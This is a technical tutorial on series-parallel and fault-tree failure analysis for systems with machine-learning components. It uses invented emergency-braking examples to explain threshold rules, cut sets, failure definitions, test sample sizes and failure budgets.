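# Series-parallel failure analysis for systems with machine-learning components

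## How a system's failure limit follows from its parts

Series-parallel failure analysis is a reliability engineering method for working out when a system fails, based on when its parts fail. A chain breaks as soon as one link breaks, so it can hold only as much as its weakest link. If two chains hang side by side and each can hold the whole load, the load drops only after both have broken. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a textbook chapter for civil engineers, gives the example of flood defences: if one segment in a ring of dikes fails, water gets in, but a second ring inside the first can still keep the land dry.

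Engineers developed the method for hardware, where they usually want to know how many hours a part will last. Many systems now contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image detector or a language model. These components do not wear out. When their parameters are fixed, whether they fail depends on how hard their input is. For such systems, the analysis therefore replaces hours of service with stress, which is any quantity that makes failure more likely as it grows, such as image noise or fog density.

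### One detector under rising noise

In this invented example, a car's emergency brake relies on a camera-based pedestrian detector. Every frame with a pedestrian in it is a demand, an occasion on which the system must give a correct output. An engineer picks one such frame and adds increasing amounts of random noise to its pixels. The detector still finds the pedestrian at noise level 9 but misses him at level 10 and every higher level. Its failure threshold on this frame, the stress at which it starts to fail, is therefore 10.

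On another frame, where the pedestrian stands closer to the camera, the same detector may not fail until stress reaches 25. A threshold therefore depends on both the component and the demand. A specification instead gives a limit, which consists of one stress value for a component or system and the failure probability that its users accept at that value. The analysis has to start with thresholds because, on a single demand, each threshold is just a number and the arithmetic needs no probability.

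This set-up is known in reliability engineering as the stress-strength model, which *Optimal Designs in Multicomponent Stress Strength Reliability* (2026) traces to Church and Harris. In that model, a component has a random strength, meets a random stress, and works if its strength exceeds the stress. The failure threshold here corresponds to the strength.

### Structure functions

In the theory, each component and the system as a whole have only two possible states, 1 for working and 0 for failed. The structure function $\phi$ gives the system's state from the states of its components. McGraw-Hill's *Reliability* (2021), a textbook chapter, uses a car to explain the common cases.

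A series system fails as soon as any one component fails. A car needs both its engine and its transmission, so

$$\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n = \min(x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

A parallel system fails only when all its components fail. If either the front or the rear brakes alone will stop the car well enough, the brakes form a parallel system, and

$$\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = 1 - (1-x_1)\cdots(1-x_n) = \max(x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

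A k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n components work, so $\phi$ is 1 when the component states add up to k or more. An example from McGraw-Hill is a truck with eight tyres that can still drive, with difficulty, on four. Series systems (k = n) and parallel systems (k = 1) are the two extremes.

With learned components, software often determines how the components are arranged. Suppose three detectors examine the same frame, and a combiner (the rule or module that merges the outputs of redundant components) decides whether to brake. If the combiner brakes only when all three detectors report a pedestrian, a single miss prevents braking, so the detectors are in series. If one report is enough, they are in parallel. If two reports are required, the system uses two-out-of-three voting.

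These labels are right only for missed pedestrians, and they swap for false alarms. If a car brakes whenever any one detector reports a pedestrian, a single false report makes it brake unnecessarily, so the same software is a series system for false alarms. An analyst therefore has to specify the type of failure before calling a system series or parallel.

### The threshold rules

Let $T_i$ be the failure threshold of component i on a given demand, and let every component face the same stress s. Component i works exactly when $T_i > s$.

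A series system works at stress s exactly when every component's threshold exceeds s, so the system's threshold is the smallest of the component thresholds. A parallel system works exactly when at least one component's threshold exceeds s, so its threshold is the largest.

The threshold of a k-out-of-n system is the (n−k+1)th smallest of its components' thresholds. This is because at least k thresholds exceed a given level exactly when the kth largest does, and the kth largest is the (n−k+1)th smallest. *Optimal Designs in Multicomponent Stress Strength Reliability* reaches the same number by counting failures, since a system that needs s of its v components fails once v−s+1 of them have failed. Murtza, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems*, also use the (n−k+1)th smallest, for components with several levels of performance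 between perfect functioning and complete failure.

Suppose the detectors have thresholds of 10 (A), 14 (B) and 20 (C) on one frame. The series arrangement fails at 10, two-out-of-three voting fails at 14, the second-smallest threshold, and the parallel arrangement fails at 20.

The next arrangement adds a tracker, which takes the voted detections and estimates where the pedestrian is heading. The brake works only if both the vote and the tracker work, so the tracker is in series with the voted group. If the voted group's threshold is 14 and the tracker's is 12, the system's threshold is min(14, 12) = 12. The table shows how all four arrangements behave as the noise rises.

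| Noise level | Detectors still working | All three needed | Two of three | Any one | Two of three, then tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 | A, B, C | works | works | works | works |
| 10 to below 12 | B, C | fails | works | works | works |
| 12 to below 14 | B, C | fails | works | works | fails |
| 14 to below 20 | C | fails | fails | works | fails |
| 20 and above | none | fails | fails | fails | fails |

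An engineer can use this simple calculation to see where not to spend money. Replacing A with a much better detector, whose threshold is 30, would raise the vote's limit from 14 to 20, but the system's limit would stay at 12 because of the tracker.

### Cut sets and the general rule

Some layouts cannot be reduced to series and parallel blocks, and for those an analyst needs cut sets. A cut set is a set of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a cut set. The system with the vote and the tracker has four minimal cut sets: the tracker alone, A with B, A with C, and B with C.

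A system fails when all the components of at least one minimal cut set have failed. As the stress rises, a given cut set is complete once the stress reaches the largest threshold in it, and the system goes down with whichever cut set is complete first. Writing $K_1, K_2, \ldots$ for the minimal cut sets, the system's threshold is

$$T_S = \min_j \, \max_{i \in K_j} T_i.$$

For the braking system, the largest threshold in each of the four cut sets is 12, 14, 20 and 20 respectively, and the smallest of these is 12, as before. *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components* describes the rule as taking the state of the "best" component in the "worst" minimal cut.

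A five-component network from McGraw-Hill shows why the rule is useful. The network works if components 1 and 4 work, or 2 and 5, or 1, 3 and 5. Component 3 is a bridge between two routes, and the layout can't be reproduced by nesting series and parallel blocks if each component is used only once. The minimal cut sets are {1, 2}, {4, 5}, {1, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. If components 1 to 5 have thresholds of 10, 14, 20, 12 and 16, the largest thresholds in the cut sets are 14, 16, 16 and 20. The network fails at the smallest of these, 14. Checking the routes gives the same result, because the route through 2 and 5 works until 14 and both other routes contain component 1, which fails at 10.

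Dukhovny and Marichal (2011), in *Reliability of systems with dependent components based on lattice polynomial description*, prove the rule for every system that never gets worse when a component gets better, except systems that always work or never work. Reliability engineers call such systems coherent, though some, including Murtza and colleagues, also require that every component affect the result. The proof checks whether each component's lifetime exceeds an arbitrary time t, recording 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The larger of two lifetimes exceeds t exactly when at least one of them does, and the smaller exactly when both do, so the formula in lifetimes reduces to the structure function at every t. The theorem is about lifetimes, but the proof uses nothing about time except that it runs in one direction, so it works equally well with a noise level in place of time.

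The rule also bounds a system's failure limit. Dukhovny and Marichal (2008), in *Reliability analysis of semicoherent systems through their lattice polynomial descriptions*, note that a coherent system's life always lies between the shortest and the longest component life. Any voting scheme over these three detectors therefore fails at a noise level between 10 and 20, inclusive. If a supplier reports that an ensemble withstands noise of 25 on a frame where its best member fails at 20, either a measurement is wrong or the system does not meet one of the conditions below.

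### Fault trees

A fault tree traces a system failure down through gates to the component failures that cause it. Ericson (1999) credits the method to H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, who worked with A. Mearns around 1961 on the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile. A Boeing manual gives the year as 1962. Dave Haasl of Boeing recognized that the technique was useful in 1963, and the company then applied it to the whole missile. By 1975 Haasl was helping to teach it at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and the course led to the NRC's fault tree handbook.

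The mathematics developed in the same years, partly at the same company. Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders set out the theory of coherent systems in a 1961 paper, and Barlow and Proschan published a standard textbook on it in 1965. *System Structure and the Existence of a System Life* (1963), by Esary and Marshall, two researchers at Boeing's laboratories, is the most important paper for the idea of a threshold.

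*PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) names the Federal Aviation Administration and the NRC among the bodies that require fault trees, and gives a small example from an oil and gas pipeline. The top event is corrosion of the pipe. It has an AND gate, because corrosion needs both water and an acid medium. The acid medium has an OR gate, because any one of hydrogen sulphide, oxygen or carbon dioxide is enough. The water and the three gases are the basic events, or leaves. The tree has three minimal cut sets, each made up of water and one of the gases.

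Fault trees usually use 1 to mean failed, whereas the structure functions above use 1 to mean working. An OR gate in a fault tree therefore describes a series system, and an AND gate describes a parallel one. A voting gate counts failures, so the truck that needs four of its eight tyres becomes a gate that trips when five have failed. The difference is easy to miss in two-out-of-three voting, because the system needs two working parts and also fails when two have failed.

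A system's failure threshold is calculated by working up its fault tree one gate at a time. An OR gate's threshold is the smallest of its input thresholds, an AND gate's is the largest, and that of a gate that trips on k failures is the kth smallest. In the braking system, the top event "pedestrian missed" has an OR gate over the tracker and a voting gate. The voting gate trips on two failures and has input thresholds of 10, 14 and 20, so its threshold is 14. The tracker's threshold is 12, so the threshold for the top event is also 12.

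The same component may appear in several places in a tree, as happens when someone rewrites a layout in terms of its cut sets. Rao (2009), in *An Algebra of Fault Tolerance*, shows how to turn any nesting of series and parallel blocks into a series of parallel groups, which involves copying components from one group to another. This repetition does not affect thresholds, because the minimum of a number and itself is that number, but it does affect failure probabilities, because multiplying a probability by itself changes it. The tree will include these probabilities once there is a failure budget to divide.

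### When the rules are exact

The derivation assumed that every component faces the same stress. Three detectors that share a camera meet this condition, but detectors with separate cameras may not, because rain can blur one lens and not another. Suppose two detectors with separate cameras and thresholds of 10 and 20 run in parallel, so the rule gives a system threshold of 20. If the noise is 5 on the first camera and 25 on the second, the system works, although the worst noise is above 20. If the noise is 12 and 21, the system fails, although the average is only 16.5. No single noise figure is therefore enough to determine whether the system works. Combining margins (threshold minus stress) instead of thresholds fixes this. The margins are 5 and −5 in the first case, where the larger is positive, and −2 and −1 in the second, where both are negative. Structural engineers do something similar.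 *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues, 2023) describes each component by a function that drops to zero or below when the component fails, and such functions typically combine through minima and maxima.

A component's threshold must not depend on the state of another component. McGraw-Hill's example is a part whose heat changes its neighbour's chance of surviving. Similarly, a tracker could tolerate noise up to 12 while three detectors feed it, but only up to 11 once detector A has failed at 10. The system would then fail at 11, and no measurement of the tracker with all the detectors working would reveal this.

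The rule also requires failure to persist as the stress rises. Esary and Marshall say that a device "has a life" if it works without interruption up to some moment and stays failed afterwards, and they prove that a coherent system has a life if all its components do. A learned component is not guaranteed to stay failed. For example, detector D might miss the pedestrian between noise levels 10 and 12, detect him again, and then miss him from 18 upwards, while detector E misses him from 14 upwards. With the two in parallel, applying the rule to their first failures gives a limit of 14, but the system works until 18 because D is working again when E fails.

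For a coherent system, that error is always on the safe side as long as each threshold is the stress at which the component *first* fails, because below the computed limit every minimal cut set still contains a component that has not failed. Coarse testing can miss the first failure and make the computed limit too high. An engineer who tests D at 9, 13 and 17 finds nothing wrong and puts its threshold somewhere above 17. With D and E in series, the computed limit is then 14, but the system starts to fail at 10.

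A system is not coherent if repairing a component can make it fail, which can happen when two errors cancel. Suppose the detector overstates distances by a tenth once the noise reaches 10, and the tracker understates them by a tenth from 14 upwards. The distance is wrong between 10 and 14 but almost right above 14, where repairing the tracker would make the system fail. This system therefore has no single noise level below which it works and above which it fails. Esary and Marshall show that systems that are not coherent normally lack such a threshold. If the components can fail in roughly any order, a system that has a life, meaning a single point at which it fails for good, must be coherent.

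The rules assume that the combiner is perfect, but a voter can also fail. It has to decide whether two boxes in an image mark the same person, and enough noise shifts the boxes so much that it decides wrongly. The voter therefore has its own threshold and belongs in the tree, in series with the group it serves. If the voter fails at a noise level of 13, the group's limit can be no higher than 13, even if the detectors could tolerate more. Dukhovny and Marichal's 2008 paper shows that placing one extra component in series with a system is equivalent to placing it in series with each of the system's components.

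Some combiners do not fit this scheme. *System reliability and weighted lattice polynomials* (2007) states the minimum and maximum rules for units that are either on or off, but a combiner that averages confidence scores uses the scores themselves. If each detector reports a pedestrian when its score is at least 0.5, scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9 mean that two detectors have failed, but the average is 0.6 and the car brakes. With scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, only one detector has failed, but the average is 0.4 and the system misses the pedestrian. The system's state does not follow from the states of its components, so there is no structure function. It is better to treat the whole averaging group as one component and measure its threshold directly.

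This result does not require the components to fail independently. If A, B and C learned from the same images and tend to fail on the same frames, their thresholds will rise and fall together from one demand to the next, but on any one frame the vote still fails at the second smallest threshold. Dukhovny and Marichal prove their formula for dependent lifetimes, and *Comparing the reliability of coherent systems with heterogeneous, dependent and distribution-free components* (2026) uses the same minimum and maximum for dissimilar, possibly dependent components. Correlation does affect the system's limit, because it changes how often several thresholds are low at once.

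The rules have to be applied to each demand separately, however, because applying them to averages gives wrong answers. On a second frame, A, B and C have thresholds of 18, 9 and 12. The arrangement that needs all three detectors fails at 10 on the first frame and at 9 on the second, an average of 9.5. The detectors' own averages over the two frames are 14, 11.5 and 16, and the smallest of these, 11.5, overstates the system's average limit. For the arrangement that needs only one detector, the largest of these averages, 16, understates the true average of 19.

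## Defining failure and measuring the limit of a learned component

In the braking example, the detectors' thresholds were given. For a real detector, an engineer has to decide which wrong outputs count as failures and then measure the thresholds.

### Which wrong outputs are failures

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "error". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), an industry white paper on aircraft, trains and cars, uses the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie's definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service. In machine learning, an error is any difference between a prediction and the right answer, and many such errors never lead to failures.

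Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian 150 metres away and draws its box slightly too far to the left around another 15 metres away. A benchmark may mark both as wrong. The distant miss does not affect an emergency brake that acts only within 40 metres, because the detector will have many more frames in which to detect that pedestrian before he comes within that range. The misplaced box is harmless if the tracker still places the nearer pedestrian in the car's path, but it is a failure if the shift places him on the pavement. A usable definition of failure therefore needs numbers. One such definition might be that the detector fails if a pedestrian within 40 metres and in the car's path gets no box, or gets one more than 30 centimetres out of position.

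Analysts can find such a definition by working down from the accident. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this for an underwater inspection robot in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They examined the data flows between the robot's parts and asked what would happen if a value was late, wrong or missing. A misclassified object could lead to erratic navigation, which could bring the robot too close to a pipeline, so they made misclassification a basic event in the fault tree for that accident.

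They also give a simpler example with traffic lights. Mistaking a red light for green is dangerous, while other mix-ups only affect performance. An engineer should count the two kinds of error separately because they lead to different top events. Overall accuracy combines them, so neither probability can be calculated from it.

Language models rarely come with a specification, so the definition of failure is more open to choice. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats every reliability figure as conditional on a stated definition of failure. In one of its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 programming tasks with one attempt, and 49.4% when any of three attempts could pass. The higher figure applies only to a system that can tell which attempt succeeded, for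 example by running the tests itself. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used a strict definition for models that read the official hazard statements for a chemical. An answer was correct only if the whole list matched the register, so leaving out one warning was a failure.

### Three kinds of limit

After defining failure, an engineer can state a component's limit in three ways, which require different tests and are used differently in a fault tree.

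| Kind of limit | How to obtain it | Use in a fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per demand | Test on demands drawn from the mix that the system meets in use | Probability of a basic event |
| Stress level at an accepted failure probability | Plot failures against noise, fog or another stress and read off the level | Probability of a basic event at a given stress |
| Perturbation size for one input | Prove that no smaller disturbance causes a failure, or search for one that does | Bounds on one threshold, with no probability attached |

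### Failure probability per demand

This kind of limit depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of demands that the system meets in use, with their frequencies. Suppose 90% of the detector's demands come in clear air, 9% in light fog and 1% in dense fog, and that it fails on 0.01%, 0.1% and 5% of them respectively. Its failure probability per demand is

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.09 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.00068.$$

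Dense fog accounts for only one demand in a hundred but nearly three quarters of the failures. A test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy images would give a very different figure unless the engineer reweighted the results. Dong and colleagues point out that developers usually balance their training data this way because they want the model to work in every category.

For a component that has to be very reliable, the usual plan is to test it until it has passed so many demands that a worse component would almost certainly have failed. A component with failure probability p gets through n independent demands without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The engineer chooses n so that this probability is no larger than a small number α:

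$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p}.$$

The approximation works because ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so showing that the failure probability is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. At 99% confidence, it takes about 46,000.

"95% confidence" means that a component with a failure probability of 0.0001 or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a component that has passed is good enough also depends on how good such components tend to be, so it may not be 95%.

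The test is hard to pass, even for a component that meets the requirement. A detector with a true failure probability of 0.00005, half the permitted value, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 demands. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector needs a failure probability about 28 times lower than the permitted value. An engineer can plan from the start to tolerate one failure, but the test then needs about 47,400 demands. If the detector fails, the engineer can't retrain it on that image and continue the count, because the retrained detector is a new component.

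### Why repeated runs do not count

If the detector is deterministic, 30,000 demands require 30,000 different images, because running an image again returns the same answer. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 images ten times each to save effort, and one image in 10,000 defeats the detector every time. The chance that none of these images is among the 3,000 is $(1-0.0001)^{3000}$, or 74%, so a component that should pass at most 5% of the time would pass far more often.

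Language models often answer differently from run to run, so repeats do reveal something about them, namely how often the model fails on *that* input. They still don't reveal how it does on other inputs. If each of several inputs gets m runs, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same input, then n runs carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

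independent demands. With ρ = 0, every run counts in full, and with ρ = 1 only the number of different inputs matters.

An experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues shows how much a result can change when substances, rather than calls, are counted as independent demands. They gave nine chemical substances to each of three models ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in its 90 calls. The upper end of its estimated failure probability was 3.6% when they counted calls and 33.5% when they counted substances. The zero-failure formula gives similar limits at 95% confidence, about 3.3% for 90 independent successes and 28% for nine. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on seven of its 87 usable calls, all for the same substance.

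Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so an engineer who wants independent demands should count a pedestrian who appears in 200 frames as one encounter and define failure for the whole encounter. A testing budget is usually better spent on new inputs than on repeated runs of the same ones. Independence between demands does not show that components fail independently of each other, which has to be established with separate data.

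### A stress level read from a curve

To find a stress limit, an engineer tests the component at several levels of noise or fog and plots the share of correct outputs at each. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, plot such curves for image classifiers under deliberate attacks of growing size. They set a viability threshold τ, the lowest accuracy at which the classifier is still of use, and find the stress at which accuracy first drops below it:

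$$D_\tau = \inf\{\delta : a(\delta) < \tau\},$$

where a(δ) is the accuracy at stress δ. If a brake's users accept a 1% failure probability at the limit, τ is 99%.

McCoppin and colleagues also compute the area under the curve up to this point. The area is useful for ranking classifiers, but it mixes stress with accuracy, so the figure to use in a fault tree is D. Their suggested default for τ is also unsuitable for safety work, because a classifier can meet it by doing only somewhat better than guessing. With a thousand classes, that means an accuracy of 1.7%.

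The curve has a direct link to the failure thresholds. If every frame that has failed stays failed as the stress rises, the share of frames that have failed at stress s is the share whose threshold is at or below s:

$$F(s) = \Pr(T \le s).$$

A limit with an accepted failure probability of 1% is therefore the stress level by which the detector has failed on 1% of frames. If the detector does not fail on any of 1,000 independent frames at a fog level, we can conclude only that its failure probability there is below 0.3%. A limit with an accepted failure probability of 0.01% needs about 30,000 independent frames at the fog level where the limit is set.

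In a fault tree, F(s) is the probability of the basic event when the stress is s. If the tree covers normal use, the engineer averages F over the stresses that occur, as in the calculation with three kinds of weather. The minimum and maximum rules apply to the thresholds on each frame, so an engineer who wants to use them needs to keep the results for each frame as well as the curve.

A curve is valid only for the stress on its horizontal axis. Random noise usually does much less harm than an attack of the same size, because the attacker picks the worst pattern they can find. A curve measured under attack is therefore a poor estimate of how a detector performs in rain, and good performance in rain does not show that the detector can withstand an attack.

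### A perturbation size for one input

Each input has its own perturbation size, which is the smallest disturbance, such as the smallest change to any pixel, that makes the component fail on that input. Engineers can bound this number from below by proof or from above by search.

A verification program tries to prove that no disturbance up to a given size changes the detector's correct answer. If it succeeds at size 3, then 3 is a lower bound on the threshold. The threshold may be higher, because exact proofs take too much computation for large networks, and the program may run out of time at sizes the detector would still handle correctly. A search, usually an attack that follows the network's gradients, looks for a disturbance that causes a failure. If it finds one of size 8, then 8 is an upper bound on the threshold, though a better search might find one of size 5.

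These two results show that the component meets a requirement to withstand disturbances of size 2 and fails a requirement of 9, but they leave a requirement of 6 undecided. Only the proof can support a safety claim. A search that finds no failure up to size 8 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a better search might find one.

In a fault tree, the components' bounds give both a lower and an upper bound for a series system, but only a lower bound for a parallel one. Suppose detectors A and B receive the same image, A's threshold lies between 3 and 8, and B's lies between 5 and 6. In series, the system's threshold lies between 3 and 6, the smaller of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. In parallel, the system's threshold is at least 5, because B's is. It may exceed 8, because the disturbance that defeats A may differ from the one that defeats B.

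A proof must also show that the answer is correct. Many robustness measurements check only whether the answer stays the same. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every input "dog", which is useless but counts as perfectly robust because its answer never changes. Even a proof that the answer is correct doesn't give a probability of failure, because it covers one input and doesn't account for how often such inputs occur.

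### From local robustness to a failure probability

Dong and colleagues combine many such local results into one failure probability. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and proceed in four steps.

1. They choose the size of the cells. It has to be smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different correct labels, so that all inputs in a cell should share one correct answer.
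2. They estimate how often an input from each cell turns up in use. For this they smooth the available data into a continuous density, which gives the cell's weight, $\text{Op}_i$.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong. This gives the cell's failure probability, $\lambda_i$.
4. They add up the cells, weighting each by how often it occurs:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i \, \lambda_i.$$

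The result, λ, is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input, so it can serve as the probability of a basic event. The method also propagates the uncertainty of the estimates through the sum to give an upper confidence bound on λ.

On a two-dimensional test problem from Siemens Mobility with 62,500 cells, the model's average failure probability over all cells was 0.0030. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raised the average to 0.0049, because the errors clustered near the boundary between the classes, where many of the inputs also fell.

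The error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, almost four times λ. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model is robust. But if the test data come from the operational profile, this error rate estimates the same probability as λ, so the gap needs an explanation. A small test set could explain it, and so could the way the method labels cells that contain no data. It labels each one by a vote among the model's own predictions for random points in the cell, so if the model is wrong about most of the cell, the method counts the model's wrong answers there as right.

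The published confidence bounds also need checking before anyone relies on them. For the same problem, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.0049, but its formula gives a bound of about 0.0088 with that variance. The printed bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Real images have far too many dimensions to divide into cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a second network, estimate the weights in that smaller space, and test a random sample of regions around real images. Formal proofs could also supply $\lambda_i$, if the engineer counts everything outside the proved part of a cell as a failure. This hardly helps with images. In a 28-by-28-pixel picture, a proved region half as wide as its cell covers $2^{-784}$ of the cell, so practically the whole cell would count as failing. Sampling is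 therefore the only practical source of $\lambda_i$ for images, and the result assumes that real inputs spread evenly within a cell, which may not be true of camera noise.

### HIP-LLM

Zhao also worked with Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on HIP-LLM, a proposed method for language models. It uses test results on different kinds of task to calculate the probability that the model will complete the next n tasks without a failure. It does not consider small disturbances.

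The engineer first divides use into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. For every subdomain there is a count of C successes in N tests. The method assumes that success rates within a domain resemble one another, so a subdomain with few tests borrows strength from the rest. If the domain's typical success rate is μ, and ν is the number of tests that this expectation is worth, the estimate for the subdomain is

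$$\frac{C + \mu\nu}{N + \nu}.$$

If μ = 0.85 and ν = 50, a subdomain with 6 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of 0.81, which comes mostly from its neighbours. With 600 successes in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 0.61, and the neighbours have little effect on it.

Nobody knows μ and ν exactly, so the method gives them probability distributions whose parameters can vary within ranges that the engineer chooses. It repeats the calculation for many settings within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results. The paper explains how to turn a vague belief, such as a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, into such ranges, but its example needs care because some combinations within the suggested ranges correspond to an expected success rate of only 0.67.

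The final step is to weight the subdomains and domains by the operational profile to get an overall success probability, $p_L$. For n independent tasks, the probability of no failure is $p_L^n$, so a model that succeeds on 87% of tasks completes ten in a row about a quarter of the time. Even after 30,000 demands without a failure, an engineer who started with no opinion about the failure probability can give only an even chance that the next 30,000 will also be free of failures.

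HIP-LLM's intervals express doubt about the prior assumptions. They do not, as published, cover doubt about the profile. The method allows for uncertain weights, but the experiments fix them in proportion to the size of each benchmark and then change some by hand. Tunctürk and colleagues, who extend HIP-LLM to systems of several agents, supply a formula that fills this gap. If $m_k$ of M logged demands are of type k, that type's expected share lies between

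$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s},$$

where s is the weight given to prior opinion. Suppose a log of 200 demands for the pedestrian detector contains 180 in clear air, 18 in light fog and 2 in dense fog. With s = 2, the share of dense fog lies between 1% and 2%, and the detector's failure probability between about 0.0007 and 0.0012. Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log, so they have not tried the formula on real data.

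On simulated data with a known answer, HIP-LLM was about as accurate as a textbook calculation without any hierarchy. Its advantage is showing how much the answer depends on the prior. But some of the printed results can't be right. Two of the paper's ranges for the median lie outside their own 90% intervals, and the text ranks Claude Haiku 3.5 last on a reading test where the accuracy table ranks it first. Engineers who want to use the method should rerun the published code instead of copying figures from the paper.

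The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. If an agent carries its memory from one task to the next, a mistake in one task can cause mistakes in later ones.

### How a single limit can mislead

A detector's failure rate over many frames can rise and then fall as the stress increases, just as detector D recovered on a single frame before failing for good. A detector trained mostly on images of clear air and dense fog, with few in between, might fail on 0.1% of frames in clear air, 3% at fog density 2, 1% at density 4 and 6% at density 6. If the accepted failure probability is 2%, the limit lies below density 2, because McCoppin and colleagues define it as the first crossing. Tests only at densities 0, 4 and 6 would miss that crossing and put the limit between 4 and 6.

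The curve can rise steadily even if single frames fail, work and fail again as the fog thickens, because other frames may fail for the first time at the densities where these recover. F(s) is then no longer the distribution of the thresholds, and more frames have failed at some density up to s than the curve shows.

A change in the input mix alters a failure probability even if the component stays the same. If the car with the pedestrian detector moves to a region where 15% of demands come in light fog and 5% in dense fog, its failure probability rises fourfold, from 0.00068 to 0.0027. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4o, which answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. GPT-4o's overall success rate is 87% when the harder test makes up 10% of the mix and 59% when it makes up 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did about equally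 well on both tests, the same change in mix lowers the rate only from 89% to 85%. An engineer who keeps the results for each type of demand can quickly recalculate the total when the mix changes, instead of having to test again.

Retraining a component can improve one limit while making another worse. McCoppin and colleagues compared classifiers trained against attacks of different sizes. Training against large attacks improved accuracy under large attacks but lowered it under small ones. With a viability threshold of 70%, training against moderate attacks gave the better score. For a detector that operates in clear air on nine demands out of ten, a higher limit in heavy noise may not be worth a small loss in clear air. Dong and colleagues report a similar trade-off in a ground robot that reads traffic signs, where training against attacks made the detector more robust but less accurate,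 and possibly less reliable overall.

After retraining, the engineer has to run the 30,000 demands again, and any failed images added to the training set no longer count as test demands. The old results can still inform the prior in a method such as HIP-LLM, if the engineer has reason to think the new version resembles the old one. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the engineer may not notice that it has changed. Tunctürk and colleagues did not fix a dated version of GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so anyone who repeats their test may be testing a different model. They recommend rerunning the assessment whenever the model version, the prompt or the mix of inputs changes.

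## Drawing the fault tree and dividing the failure budget

Once an engineer has defined failure and measured each component's failure probability, they can use a fault tree to calculate the failure probability of the whole system. They can also work backward from a target for the system to a budget for each component, which is the highest failure probability that the component may have.

This section's example is a new design for the emergency brake, again with invented numbers. A camera detector and a radar classifier both look for obstacles, and each misses 1% of them. A combiner passes on any obstacle that at least one of them reports. A tracker works out whether the obstacle is in the car's path, and if it is, the brakes stop the car. The tracker fails on 0.0001 of demands, the combiner on 0.00001 and the brakes on 0.000001.

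### From the system failure down to the components

The analysis starts with one precisely worded failure, such as "the car does not brake for an obstacle that is within 40 metres and in its path". In this example, a demand is one encounter with such an obstacle. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends starting from failure because people agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success. They may disagree about whether a slower flight than planned is a success, but they agree that a crash is a failure.

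The engineer then asks what could directly cause this failure, and asks the same about each cause. For the brake, this gives the following tree:

- The car does not brake for an obstacle (OR)
  - Neither channel reports the obstacle (AND)
    - The camera detector misses it
    - The radar classifier misses it
  - The combiner drops a report
  - The tracker loses the obstacle
  - The brakes fail

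The combiner, tracker and brakes count as failing only if they received correct input. Otherwise, an obstacle that both channels missed would also count against the tracker. To measure the tracker's failure probability, an engineer should run it on the channels' real output and count only the demands on which at least one channel found the obstacle. A tracker tested on perfect boxes may do better than it will on the road, where the boxes are slightly misplaced.

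Whether a detector's miss counts as a failure also depends on the components that come after the detector. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a sensor that identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames. If the tracker can bridge a gap of one frame, the missed detection is not a failure.

The engineer also has to decide how far down to extend the tree. NASA's rule is to continue to the level where failure data exist or to the level that captures the dependencies between parts, whichever is more detailed. For learned components, these levels can be far apart. A test measures the camera detector's miss rate directly, so data exist at the level of the detector. But if the camera and the radar share a power supply, the tree has to extend down to the power supply.

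### Finding the minimal cut sets

Engineers find cut sets by writing the tree as an equation, with a plus sign for OR and a product for AND. With C for the camera detector, R for the radar classifier, K for the combiner, T for the tracker and B for the brakes, the system failure is

$$CR + K + T + B.$$

Each term is a minimal cut set. Three of the five components can therefore cause the failure alone, and the other two only together.

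The algebra becomes useful when a component appears more than once. Suppose the camera and the radar do share a power supply, P. Each channel fails if its own software fails or the power does, so the AND gate gives

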